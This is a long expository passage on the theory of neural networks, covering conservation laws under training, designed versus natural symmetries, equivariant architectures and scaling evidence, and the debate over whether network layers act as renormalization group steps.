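The momentum of an isolated system has stayed constant in every experiment physicists have done. When friction slows a puck, the ice and the Earth gain the momentum it loses, so the total does not change. But no other part of a network gains what u² − v² loses when it shrinks during training. Whether and how u² − v² changes depends on how the network is trained.

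| Training | What happens to u² − v² |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | Stays constant |
| Gradient descent with step size η | Changes by a factor of 1 − η²r² per step, and stops changing when the error r is zero |
| Gradient flow with weight decay λ | Shrinks as exp(−2λt) |
| SGD with lasting noise | Shrinks to zero |
| Langevin training without weight decay | Spreads without limit |
| Simplified Adam, infinitely small steps | Usually changes, while \|u\| − \|v\| stays constant |

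The conservation laws also depend on the architecture. If the neurons use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU, rescaling changes what the network computes, and each neuron's law no longer holds. Designers therefore determine the conservation laws when they choose an architecture, which limits how much those laws can explain.

A conservation law that breaks by a known amount is still useful for prediction. Anyone who knows the starting weights and the weight decay can predict the sums of the weights before a softmax for an entire run of SGD. Scale symmetry also allows a prediction without data. Finite steps lengthen the weight vector and weight decay shortens it. Once these effects balance, which takes tens of thousands of steps with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the vector turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step. For these values that is a quarter of a degree, whatever the network is learning.

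Proofs that rely on exact conservation can often be made to work with a weaker assumption. Du and colleagues studied gradient descent on the problem of writing one matrix as a product of two. They showed that the two factors stay nearly balanced if the step size shrinks fast enough, and that this near-balance guarantees that gradient descent finds a best solution.

None of these laws predicts the loss by itself. A conserved quantity describes the weights along directions in which the network's function does not change, so two networks can give identical outputs and have very different values of the quantity. The value still affects how quickly a network then learns and how sharply curved a minimum it reaches, as the two runs that started from uv = 0.2 illustrate.

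## Symmetries chosen by designers and symmetries fixed by nature

Engineers can remove a conservation law from a network by changing its architecture, which no physicist can do to the conservation of momentum. Symmetries of nature seem to explain things partly because nobody could have chosen different ones, so it is reasonable to doubt that a symmetry that a designer chose can explain anything in the same way.

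### Symmetry as a requirement on laws

According to Wigner (1964), in *Symmetry and conservation laws*, Galileo and Newton used symmetry in their reasoning but did not think it particularly important. Wigner ranked symmetry above the laws of nature, and held that symmetries are related to laws as laws are related to events. For example, a law of gravity limits the orbits a planet can follow, and a symmetry limits which laws of gravity are possible.

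Lange (2007), in *Laws and meta-laws of nature*, asks what could justify this ranking. Physicists often explain the conservation of momentum by the fact that the laws are the same everywhere. Take two bodies on a line with potential energy U(x₁, x₂). If shifting both bodies by the same distance never changes U, then ∂U/∂x₁ + ∂U/∂x₂ = 0, so the forces on them are equal and opposite, and their total momentum stays constant. The derivation also works backwards. If momentum always stays constant, the forces must cancel, so shifting both bodies by the same distance cannot change U. The mathematics, including Noether's theorem, does not settle which fact explains the other.

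Lange argues that the symmetry explains the conservation law only if it is a requirement on the laws and not a by-product of them. Every gold cube is smaller than a cubic mile, but that does not explain why any particular cube is small. Similarly, a by-product symmetry does not explain the conservation law, because each force law just happens to have it. A symmetry that is a requirement, which Lange calls a meta-law, would still have held if the forces had been different.

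The distinction affects what counts as evidence. If physicists discover a new force, the fact that all known forces work the same way everywhere is evidence that the new one does too only if this might be a requirement on all forces. Lange compares this to a street where every family so far has two children. If that is an accident, it is not evidence that the family on the corner also has two.

### Symmetry as a by-product

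The by-product view has a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Wigner's remark that physicists derived symmetries from the laws of motion until Einstein reversed the order in 1905. Newton, for example, presented as a corollary of his laws the principle that steady motion makes no difference to mechanics. The encyclopedia also describes "accidental" symmetries, which an approximate theory has only because it leaves out heavy particles whose effects would break them.

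Philosophers called Humeans think laws merely summarize the regularities in what happens. *Symmetries as Humean Metalaws* extends this view by treating symmetries as patterns in the laws. Hicks (2018), in *What Everyone Should Say About Symmetries*, accepts that some principles help determine the equations while others follow from them, and argues that Humeans can accept this too. Hirèche, Linnemann and Michels think physics supports meta-laws, or laws about other laws, less strongly than people usually suppose. Lange leaves it to science to find out whether meta-laws exist.

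Andersen (2017) argues in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws* that the same law can be a constraint in one context and a coincidence in another. This may or may not be right about physics, but it fits networks well, because whether a law is a constraint or a coincidence in a network depends on what the engineer holds fixed.

### Symmetries that follow from the architecture

A parameter symmetry can be proved from a network's architecture. For example, reordering the hidden neurons of a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), doesn't change its output. If P is the permutation matrix that reorders them, the weights become PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ, and the output becomes W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x). Since σ acts on each entry separately, σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x), and since PᵀP = I, the output is still W₂σ(W₁x). With 10 different hidden neurons, reordering them gives 10! = 3,628,800 settings of the weights that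 compute the same function.

This symmetry passes a version of Lange's test. It still holds if the data, the loss or the optimizer changes, because the proof does not involve them. But it can disappear if someone replaces σ with a function that mixes the entries of its input. So the symmetry is a requirement on everything that happens within the architecture, but it is also a by-product of choosing that architecture.

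Within a given architecture, a symmetry chosen by designers is more secure than a symmetry of nature, which an experiment could refute. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this as an advantage of studying networks mathematically, since they are "fully artificial, abstract objects" that the laws of physics do not constrain.

### Symmetries built into the layers

Designers can also build in a data symmetry. A function f is equivariant under a transformation g if f(gx) = g f(x), meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. It is invariant if the output does not change.

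A convolution is equivariant under shifts because it applies the same weights at every position. Suppose each output is the pixel to the left, plus twice the pixel itself, plus the pixel to the right. The row 0 0 5 0 0 0 then gives 0 5 10 5 0 0. Shifting the input to 0 0 0 5 0 0 gives 0 0 5 10 5 0, which is the old output shifted by one place. The same is true for any three weights, so training cannot break the symmetry.

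Other parts of the network can break the symmetry. Many image classifiers shrink the picture by keeping only every second value. Keeping the first, third and fifth values above gives 0 10 0 for the original row and 0 5 5 for the shifted one, and neither is a shifted copy of the other. This distortion from sampling too coarsely is called aliasing. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) identifies it as the main way networks lose equivariance to continuous transformations.

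A layer that is equivariant under rotations can work with the positions of atoms. For each atom i, it computes the vector

v_i = Σ_j φ(d_ij)(x_j − x_i),

where x_i is the atom's position, d_ij is its distance from atom j, and φ is a function the network learns. Rotating the molecule leaves every distance unchanged and rotates every difference x_j − x_i, so v_i rotates too. For example, put an atom at the origin with neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let φ(1) = 3 and φ(2) = 1. Then v = (3, 2). A quarter turn moves the neighbours to (0, 1) and (−2, 0) and gives v = (−2, 3), which is the old vector after a quarter turn.

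A symmetry built into a network holds there even if it is false of the world. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang predicted that the weak nuclear force violates mirror symmetry, and when experiments confirmed this, physicists stopped assuming that symmetry for the weak force. But a digit classifier built to be invariant under 180-degree rotation will give 6 and 9 the same label, however many correctly labeled examples it is trained on.

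### Symmetries learned from examples

A network without a built-in symmetry can learn it approximately from augmented data, meaning randomly rotated or shifted training examples. If a network predicts the energy of a molecule to within 0.01 units in every orientation, its predictions for two orientations can differ by at most 0.02, because the true energy is the same in both. Any network that is accurate in all orientations is therefore approximately invariant, whatever its architecture.

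*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) reports that symmetry violations shrink as models grow and do not limit accuracy. They also tend to be larger where the prediction is worse, so a large violation can warn of a poor prediction. A chemist who needs exact symmetry can average the predictions over many rotations, which requires running the model once per rotation.

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, found that a small transformer needed few augmented copies to learn symmetries that preserve angles, such as rotations, shifts and changes of size. It needed many more copies for transformations that stretch or skew a shape, and the results were still worse.

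Attention is part of the reason. A transformer scores a pair of points x_i and x_j by x_iᵀBx_j, where B comes from its learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them, which rotation does not change. B need not have exactly this form, because attention uses only the differences between one point's scores with different points. After Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained the transformer on 16 rotated copies of each shape, its attention patterns stayed nearly the same when they rotated new shapes.

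A learned symmetry counts as a by-product under Lange's test, because the same transformer probably would not have learned it if trained only on upright shapes.

### What happens when designers leave a symmetry out

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant under rotations, reflections and shifts. Both predicted the motion of three to ten solid objects falling and colliding in a simulation. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model reached about half the loss of the ordinary one at every training budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, so the two losses fell at similar rates as the budget grew.

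According to the fitted curves, the ordinary transformer needs about 10 to 20 times as much computation to catch up. But the operation counts are idealized, and two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. Much of the advantage might therefore disappear on real hardware.

When the data was limited instead, the equivariant model's lead grew. With augmentation, the ordinary transformer became equally data-efficient, but only after training on transformed copies of the data for thousands of epochs.

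The best-known system to drop a built-in symmetry is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, attached a coordinate frame to each amino acid and used equivariant processing to position the amino acids. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the equivariant part with a network that works directly on atomic coordinates and is trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures. They had found that removing most of the equivariant part's complexity reduced accuracy only modestly, and its frames were awkward for molecules other than proteins.

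AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than a version of AlphaFold 2 adapted to protein complexes, which shows that a network can perform very well without equivariance. Because so much else changed between the two models, the comparison does not show that equivariance made AlphaFold 2 less accurate.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a larger disadvantage to leaving symmetry out. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and the forces on atoms. The loss fell as a power of the computation for all four, with an exponent that differed between them.

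| Network | Geometric features | Exponent | Loss remaining after 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.40 | 40% |

Here the gap grows with scale whether Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measure operations or training time. Neither data augmentation nor a penalty for violating the symmetry changed the exponent of the unconstrained network.

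Symmetry alone cannot explain the spread. The last three networks all have exact rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. Going from no symmetry to the simplest symmetric design adds only 0.03 to the exponent. Richer geometric features seem to matter more. Brehmer and colleagues isolated the effect of symmetry better by comparing two similar transformers, but on a different task. Both experiments were small by industrial standards.

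Other recent papers differ on how much symmetry to build in. *Zatom-1* (2026) introduces a model of molecules and materials without built-in rotational equivariance, but an equivariant counterpart learned faster and scored higher on molecules. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) recommends building in only the minimum. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes dropping built-in symmetry as a re-emerging practice and calls for more systematic side-by-side comparisons.

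### Removing parameter symmetries

Lange's test is to consider what would have happened if the laws had been different. Physicists can only reason about that, but neural network researchers can build the different network. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) did so in two ways. In one, they fixed some of each neuron's weights at large random values, in a different pattern for each neuron, so that neurons were no longer interchangeable. In the other, they replaced σ with a function that mixes the neurons' inputs through a fixed random matrix.

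Researchers have asked whether parameter symmetry explains why averaging two trained networks usually gives a bad one. A tiny ReLU network shows how it could. Let two hidden neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1, so that the output equals the input. Swapping the neurons changes both pairs to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two versions sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

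The table shows how much higher the loss was halfway between two trained networks than at the two ends, on average. For the "aligned" column, an existing method called Git Re-Basin first reordered one network's neurons to match the other's.

| Network | Standard | Aligned | Mixing function | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| Image classifier, 8 times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
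| Graph network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Lim and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones in 300 networks of each kind. The loss fell along the whole line in 26 per cent of the standard image classifiers, 87 per cent of those with the mixing function and all of those with fixed weights.

Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights, gave mixed results. Common methods approximate this distribution with a single peak, but each symmetry adds another peak. A standard 16-layer Bayesian network barely learned, reaching 14 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one with fixed weights reached 55 per cent. Fixing weights made no difference for a 20-layer residual network.

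The improvement under alignment is good evidence that permutation symmetry causes much of the trouble with averaging, because alignment changes only the order of the neurons. The results from the redesigned networks are harder to interpret. Lim and colleagues proved that the mixing function removes both permutation and rescaling symmetries, but they proved only that fixed weights remove permutation symmetries. Fixed weights still had the larger effect, so something besides the loss of exact symmetry must matter. One possible factor is that both networks in a pair shared the same fixed weights. Networks without the symmetries could also take longer to train.

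### Explanation with a condition attached

A chosen symmetry can explain the behavior that follows from it. The digit reader's half-turn symmetry explains why it confuses 6 with 9, without reference to its weights or training data. Such an explanation is as strict as any in physics, but it applies only given the network's architecture. Lange (2024), in *Explanations by Constraint*, also holds that explanations by constraint are not confined to physics. Researchers can test parts of the explanation by removing the symmetry, provided they check what else the removal changed.

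Because of the condition, a chosen symmetry cannot explain why networks in general behave as they do. The networks of Lim and colleagues learned without permutation symmetry, so it cannot be why networks learn. AlphaFold 3 predicts molecular structures well without built-in rotational symmetry, so that cannot be why networks predict them well. The symmetry of the molecules themselves, however, is fixed by nature, and any network that is accurate in all orientations must therefore be approximately symmetric, though this does not explain how a network becomes accurate.

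A chosen symmetry would explain more if designs without it failed. If the gap that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured kept growing, unconstrained networks would eventually be useless by comparison, and rotational symmetry would help explain why successful networks succeed. Symmetry under reordering the inputs might also help explain this, but both of the transformers that Brehmer and colleagues tested had it, so their experiment cannot show whether a design without it would have failed.

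Many symmetry-based methods need only the conditional form:

- deriving conserved quantities from parameter symmetries
- aligning two networks before averaging them
- counting the equivalent peaks in a Bayesian network's distribution
- guaranteeing that a prediction rotates with the molecule

In each case the user can check the condition by reading the architecture's definition. Particle physicists often write down every term that the symmetries allow and then measure the coefficients. A theorist can do this for one architecture, whose symmetries can also be read from its definition, but a theory of all networks would need a symmetry that they all share. A theorist also cannot assume that the next architecture will have the symmetries of the last ten, whereas a physicist who believes in meta-laws can assume that a newly discovered force will obey the known symmetries.

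## Are the layers of a network steps of the renormalization group?

Almost every network has layers, whatever its symmetries, so a theory based on depth could apply more widely than one based on symmetry. In an image classifier, early layers typically respond to edges and later layers to whole objects. This progression resembles the repeated coarse-graining of the renormalization group (RG), and some theorists have proposed that the layers are RG steps.

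### One real renormalization step

Decimation, the removal of every second spin, turns a row with coupling K into a similar row with a weaker coupling K′, given by tanh K′ = (tanh K)². A state's probability is proportional to its weight, exp(K × the sum of the products of neighbouring spins), and the rule comes from adding the weights for both values of each removed spin. For three spins in a row, a, s and b, each +1 or −1, the weights for s = +1 and s = −1 add up to e^(2K) + e^(−2K) if a and b are equal, and 2 if they differ. With K = 1 the two totals are 7.52 and 2, so a and b are 3.76 times as likely to be equal as to differ. A direct coupling K′ between a and b would make this ratio e^(2K′), so K′ is half the natural logarithm of 3.76, or 0.66.

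The step discards half of the spins without changing the statistics of the rest. Spins r places apart have an average product of (tanh K)^r. In the original row, a and b are two places apart, and their average product is 0.58. In the new row they are neighbours with a coupling of 0.66, so their average product is tanh 0.66, which is also 0.58.

The new row has the same kind of energy as the old one, with only K changed, so the step can be repeated. The physicist also decides beforehand to remove detail at the shortest distance. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that coarse-graining always requires choosing a resolution, though the resolution need not be a distance.

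### The mapping of Mehta and Schwab

In *Deep learning and the renormalization group*, Bény (2013) compared depth in a network with scale in physics and turned a renormalization method for quantum systems into a learning algorithm. Physicists usually assume that only nearby parts of a system interact directly, but Bény warned that this is probably false of the process that generates natural images.

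A year later, Mehta and Schwab (2014) claimed that the correspondence is exact, in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*. Their networks are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that learns without labels. Each machine has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h, all equal to +1 or −1. Each connection links a visible unit to a hidden one. The machine gives each joint state a probability proportional to exp(−E(v, h)), where the weights determine the energy E. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities of the visible states match the data as closely as possible. The hidden states then serve as data for the next machine in the stack.

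On the physics side is Leo Kadanoff's variational renormalization, an approximate method for systems too complicated for an exact sum. The physicist adds a smaller set of new spins h to the original spins v, and couples them through an adjustable function T(v, h). Summing over the original spins gives the energy H′ of the new ones:

exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(T(v, h) − H(v)),

where H is the original energy. Mehta and Schwab connect the two procedures by setting T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h). H(v) then cancels, and the right-hand side becomes the sum of exp(−E(v, h)) over v, which is proportional to the machine's probability for the hidden state h.

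| Variational renormalization | Stacked Boltzmann machines |
|---|---|
| Original spins v with energy H(v) | Visible units, with H(v) as minus the logarithm of the data's probability |
| Coarse-grained spins h | Hidden units |
| Coupling function T(v, h) | H(v) − E(v, h) |
| Energy H′(h) of the new spins | Minus the logarithm of the hidden state's probability, up to a constant |
| Next round of coarse-graining | Next machine in the stack |
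| Adjusts T to match free energies | Adjusts the weights to match probabilities |

The substitution is exact in that it involves no approximation, but it works for any E, including an untrained machine's. Mehta and Schwab call a renormalization step exact only if it also meets the "trace condition", that Σ_h exp(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v. Removing every second spin meets this condition, because exp(T) is 1 when h copies the remaining spins and 0 otherwise. A Boltzmann machine meets it only if it reproduces the data's distribution perfectly, which real machines seldom do.

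Mehta and Schwab built a network by hand that decimates the one-dimensional row. They also trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on a 40-by-40 Ising magnet just above its critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a local block of spins, and the blocks grew larger from layer to layer, although the architecture did not encode which spins were neighbours.

The local blocks suggest that the network was renormalizing, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The training included a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero, so each hidden unit could depend on only a few spins. Nearby spins in a magnet are the most strongly correlated, so a compression method with this penalty would probably find local blocks even if it was not renormalizing. Mehta and Schwab also did not check whether the couplings changed from layer to layer as renormalization requires.

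They also said that using more of the theory may be difficult because "RG is commonly applied to physical systems with many symmetries", whereas the data in deep learning often have little structure. For example, the Ising magnet looks the same after a shift by one spin, so a single coupling K′ can describe every pair of neighbours in the new row. Without that symmetry, each pair could need its own coupling.

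### The exchange with Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick

Lin and Tegmark disputed the mapping in 2016 and published their argument with Rolnick as *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017). Physicists often call a renormalization step exact if it preserves the free energy, which here is minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(−energy) over all states. Lin and colleagues showed that a machine can preserve the free energy without reproducing its data.

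An example with a single visible spin shows why. Suppose the spin behaves like a fair coin, with energy 0 for both heads and tails, so each has weight 1 and the weights sum to 2. We then add a hidden coin and give each joint state a weight of 0.75 if the visible coin is heads and 0.25 if it is tails. The four weights still sum to 2, so the free energy is unchanged, but the visible coin now lands heads three times out of four.

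In *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, Schwab and Mehta (2016) agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough, but replied that their mapping uses the stronger trace condition, which the counterexample violates. In the coin example, the sum of exp(T) over the hidden coin is 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, but the condition requires it to be 1 in both cases. Schwab and Mehta also admitted that an equation in their original paper had wrongly presented the two conditions as equivalent.

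This reply defeats the counterexample, but Lin and colleagues responded that the trace condition is not enough either. If all four states of the two coins have a weight of 0.5, the condition holds, yet the hidden coin carries no information about the visible one. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) makes the same point with a distribution that satisfies Mehta and Schwab's equations but has no correlation between hidden and visible spins. The equations therefore cannot show that a trained machine coarse-grains its data, and finding out requires examining the machine itself.

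The other objection concerns how each procedure determines what to keep. A physicist who renormalizes a magnet wants its large-scale properties, such as its magnetization, so they discard short-range detail. Lin and colleagues argue that raw data do not indicate which features matter. They conclude that renormalization is a special case of supervised learning, in which someone specifies the desired answer, and not of learning without labels.

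When a network is trained with labels, the task determines what information to keep, and that information need not be large-scale. A network that detects whether someone has retouched a photograph may need the finest detail but no information about the objects in the picture. Mehta and Schwab had accepted that the task decides what is relevant in this case, and they claimed only a "generalized RG-like scheme". But a generalized scheme still needs some ordering from fine to coarse, and if that ordering is defined by what the layers discard first, every network that discards anything will fit the scheme.

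Lin and colleagues do think that depth reflects a hierarchy. In their simplified example, a choice between cat and dog determines the animal's shape and posture, which determine an image. Further steps change the position and add a background. A classifier can undo these steps one at a time, keeping only the information that bears on the original choice. This explains why depth might help, but each step of the classifier undoes a different operation, whereas decimating a row of spins repeats the same one.

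### Tests on magnets

The Ising magnet is a good test case because physicists know what renormalization does to it. Its critical temperature in two dimensions is about 2.27 in the usual units. Coarse-graining makes a magnet above that temperature look hotter and one below it look colder, so the renormalization flow leads away from the critical point.

Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, found a flow in the opposite direction. They trained a Boltzmann machine with 100 visible and 64 hidden units on 10-by-10 magnets at 25 temperatures between 0 and 6. They then gave it a new magnet, computed the hidden units, reconstructed the visible units from them, and repeated these last two steps many times. A second network estimated the temperature of each reconstruction. Whether the magnet started at 0 or at 6, the estimates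 approached the critical temperature, even when the training data left out the two temperatures nearest the critical one.

Iso and colleagues conjecture that this happens because a critical magnet has clusters of all sizes and so combines the features of every temperature in the training data. The result depends on the machine and its training. With 225 hidden units, the flow passed the critical point and continued to higher temperatures. A machine trained only on hot magnets also flowed towards high temperatures, and one trained only on magnets at temperature 0 flowed towards low ones.

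These flows are clearly not renormalization, but they do not test Mehta and Schwab's proposal directly. Iso and colleagues passed the data back and forth through one machine, always returning to 100 spins, while the proposal is about moving up through a stack in which each level has fewer units than the one below.

De Mello Koch and colleagues examined both kinds of flow. For repeated reconstruction, they measured how correlations fall with distance, using two quantities whose behaviour at the critical point is known exactly. The correlation between single spins falls by about 16 per cent when the distance doubles, and this slow fall reflects large-scale structure. The second quantity is the product of a spin with the sum of its neighbours. Its correlation falls by 75 per cent when the distance doubles, and reflects finer structure. The machine reproduced the slow fall but not the fast one,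 so its reconstructions resembled critical magnets only at large scales. Ordinary simulations of magnets of the same size reproduced both, so the small size does not explain the failure.

In stacked machines, most hidden units correlated with a local patch of the magnet, as averages over 2-by-2 blocks of spins do. Unlike block averages, some hidden units correlated with more than one patch. Patches also appeared when a single machine went directly from 1,024 units to 64, so they are evidence of local averaging but not of the same step repeated from layer to layer.

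They tested for repetition by measuring the temperature at each layer. Three rounds of block averaging gave temperatures of roughly 2.3, 4.8 and 11, about doubling each time. In a stack of three machines, when the magnet started at 2 or at the critical temperature, its temperature jumped at first and then stayed the same. When it started at 2.7, its temperature fell between the second and third layers. The jump from 2 was also in the wrong direction, because a magnet that starts below the critical temperature should look colder after each step.

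De Mello Koch and colleagues say these differences call into question the idea that layers are RG steps. One weakness of the temperature test, however, is that hidden units have no fixed positions, because reordering them is a parameter symmetry. Shuffling a cold magnet's spins and flipping half of them would make it look hot. Even a hidden layer that averaged blocks perfectly would therefore look hot unless its units were first put in order and their signs matched. The correlations with patches are the stronger evidence because they do not depend on the order of the hidden units.

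### Networks built to renormalize

Physicists can build a network that renormalizes if they include the aim of renormalization in its training. Whether networks trained without that aim also renormalize is a separate question.

In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017), Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel used a neural network to summarize a block of spins with a few hidden units. The network is trained to maximize the mutual information between the summary and the block's surroundings, which measures how much can be learned from the summary about the spins outside the block.

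Suppose a block contains two spins, one that always agrees with a distant spin and one set by an independent fair coin flip. A method that only aims to reconstruct the block from one hidden unit does equally well keeping either spin, because each carries one bit. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method keeps the spin that agrees with the distant one. This answers the objection of Lin and colleagues, because the physicist now specifies what is relevant.

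Later networks use other criteria. Li and Wang's *Neural Network Renormalization Group* (2018) transforms the data through a hierarchy of layers into hidden variables, as *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020) describes. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (Zhao, Fogler and You, 2025) introduces RGFlow, which learns a renormalization rule from data by minimizing mutual information. For a simple one-dimensional model, it learned the standard decimation rule. For a two-dimensional field theory, it found a critical point and estimated how quickly the correlation length grows near it. Unlike the decimation of a row of spins, RGFlow is reversible, so it loses no information.

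These networks are useful to physicists, but their designers gave them an objective that ordinary training lacks, so they are not evidence that an image classifier or a language model renormalizes.

### What the mapping has predicted about ordinary networks

Ordinary networks differ from stacked Boltzmann machines in ways that matter to the mapping. Most have no energy E(v, h) that defines a joint probability distribution over two neighbouring layers, and many keep the same number of units from layer to layer. A successful prediction about an ordinary network would be stronger evidence that its layers act as renormalization steps than any resemblance between the two, but researchers have found few such predictions.

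*Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (Gong and Xia, 2026) proves that training a fully connected network leads to the same end point as renormalizing its data. The proof covers data whose probability depends only on distance from the origin, and training by simulated annealing, which adds gradually decreasing noise to gradient flow. It also assumes that certain correlations in the network's output stay constant throughout training, which is close to assuming that the network renormalizes. The theorem concerns the end of a long training run, so it does not show what any single layer does.

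Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, describe earlier comparisons between layers and the RG as qualitative, and set out to make a quantitative one. They trained a residual network with six blocks to fill in missing symbols in random sequences. In some sequences a symbol's influence lasted about one step, and in others about seven. They measured the effective rank of each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions its values use. The rank fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 at the last layer for the short-memory sequences, but did not fall for the long-memory ones.

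Haggi-Mani and Rish take this as a sign that the network discards only what is irrelevant to its task, as the RG does, but their set-up makes that hard to accept. The network processes each position separately, so it cannot use neighbouring symbols to fill in a missing one, as they acknowledge. The loss also counts only the missing symbols, which all enter the network as zeros. Training therefore never rewarded the network for keeping or discarding information about the visible symbols, which are the ones whose rank they measured. The difference between the two kinds of sequence must have another cause, such as how unevenly the symbols occur.

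Even if we accept the result, it does not fit the idea that every layer is a similar step, because most of the change happened at one or two places in the network. Haggi-Mani and Rish say this challenges the simple reading of depth as scale.

Roberts and Yaida's calculation for untrained networks is a better example of depth acting as a flow, because a single rule, applied layer after layer, correctly predicts when signals explode or die out. The prediction doesn't depend on Mehta and Schwab's mapping. The rule stays the same because designers draw every layer's weights from the same kind of distribution. Training changes each layer differently, and no one has found a common rule that still holds afterward.

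Researchers have so far used the mapping to describe ordinary networks and suggest experiments, but it has produced no established numerical prediction. De Mello Koch and colleagues suggest sorting weights into relevant and irrelevant ones, as physicists sort couplings, and setting the irrelevant ones to zero. Haggi-Mani and Rish propose disturbing one layer and measuring how fast the disturbance fades in later layers, which could give the counterpart of a critical exponent. Either experiment could provide evidence against treating layers as RG steps, but that would not rule out every use of the RG. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025), for example, coarse-grains over patterns in the data instead of layers.

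## Do networks have separate scales?

Any version of the RG needs a scale, whether or not the layers supply one. Physicists can usually take theirs from distance or energy, but it is less obvious what would count as fine or coarse in a network. To say that a network has separate scales is to assume up to three things:

- **Ordering.** There is a natural way to arrange the variables from fine to coarse.
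- **Locality.** Each variable interacts mainly with variables near it.
- **A gap.** The fine variables differ greatly from the coarse ones, in size or speed for example, and there is little in between.

A network could satisfy one of these premises and not the others, and physics methods differ in which they need.

### What the gap is for

Engineers calculate how water flows through a pipe without following its molecules. Their equations are an effective theory, which describes a system at one scale and either leaves out finer detail or summarizes it in a few constants. This works because a pipe is tens of millions of times as wide as a water molecule.

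A model with two variables shows how a gap between scales limits the error from ignoring the finer one. Let y be the coarse variable and x the fine one, with energy ½y² + xy + ½Kx². For any given y, the energy is lowest at x = −y/K. Substituting this gives ½(1 − 1/K)y², so x only lowers the curvature for y from 1 to 1 − 1/K. Ignoring x therefore gives a curvature about 1 per cent too high if K = 100, but twice the true value of ½ if K = 2.

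A magnet at its critical temperature has no such gap, because it contains clusters of aligned spins of every size. The RG still works there because each step removes only the finest remaining detail. The magnet also looks statistically the same at every scale, a property called self-similarity, so the same step can be repeated.

The RG does need locality. Removing one spin from a row couples only its two neighbours, but removing one from a square grid couples four neighbours to one another, including through a term that depends on all four at once. Each time every second spin is removed from the grid, the couplings become more complicated and reach further. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues use this example in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* to warn that the procedure is exact but produces a highly non-local theory, and that cutting off the long-range couplings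 by hand makes it inexact. Physicists therefore prefer schemes that keep such couplings weak.

If a network has no gap between scales, we can't simply ignore its fine detail, but the RG could still work. A lack of locality would be a more serious problem for the RG.

### Candidates for a scale

Greenspan and colleagues want to use renormalization to interpret networks, and in particular to guarantee a known limit on how much the detail an interpretation leaves out can change the network's behaviour. They do not claim networks are renormalizable in the strict field-theory sense. They expect a network to have several possible scales, which researchers will have to find and justify by experiment. Four candidate scales come up most often.

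**Depth** orders the layers, but not necessarily from fine to coarse. Layers can also act on layers beyond the next one, because skip connections let an early layer act directly on the last.

**Kernel eigenvalues** order patterns in the network's output. For a wide network with random weights, the kernel is the covariance between the outputs for any two inputs. The output is a sum of fixed patterns, called modes, each multiplied by an independent random number whose variance is the mode's eigenvalue. Modes with large eigenvalues count as coarse, and a network learns them from fewer examples. Theorists have developed this candidate furthest, but nothing ensures that a mode interacts mainly with modes of similar eigenvalue.

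Length of text is a natural scale for language models. Grammatical roles change from word to word, while the topic or the speaker can stay the same for pages. But language models aren't explicitly trained to coarse-grain text, and the levels they learn need not match those of the kernel. Text is also not very local, since a word can depend on a name that last appeared a thousand words earlier.

**Noise level** is the scale of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in stages. Suppose one pattern in a set of images has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 0.01. Noise with a variance of 1 hides the second pattern and barely affects the first. Adding more noise therefore erases fine detail before overall composition, and the network learns to restore the composition first. Greenspan and colleagues consider this one of the clearest cases of behaviour that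 resembles renormalization. They add that it applies to individual images, whereas renormalization tracks how the description of a whole equilibrium system changes. The noise level also orders features of the images, which doesn't show how the network arranges those features in its weights.

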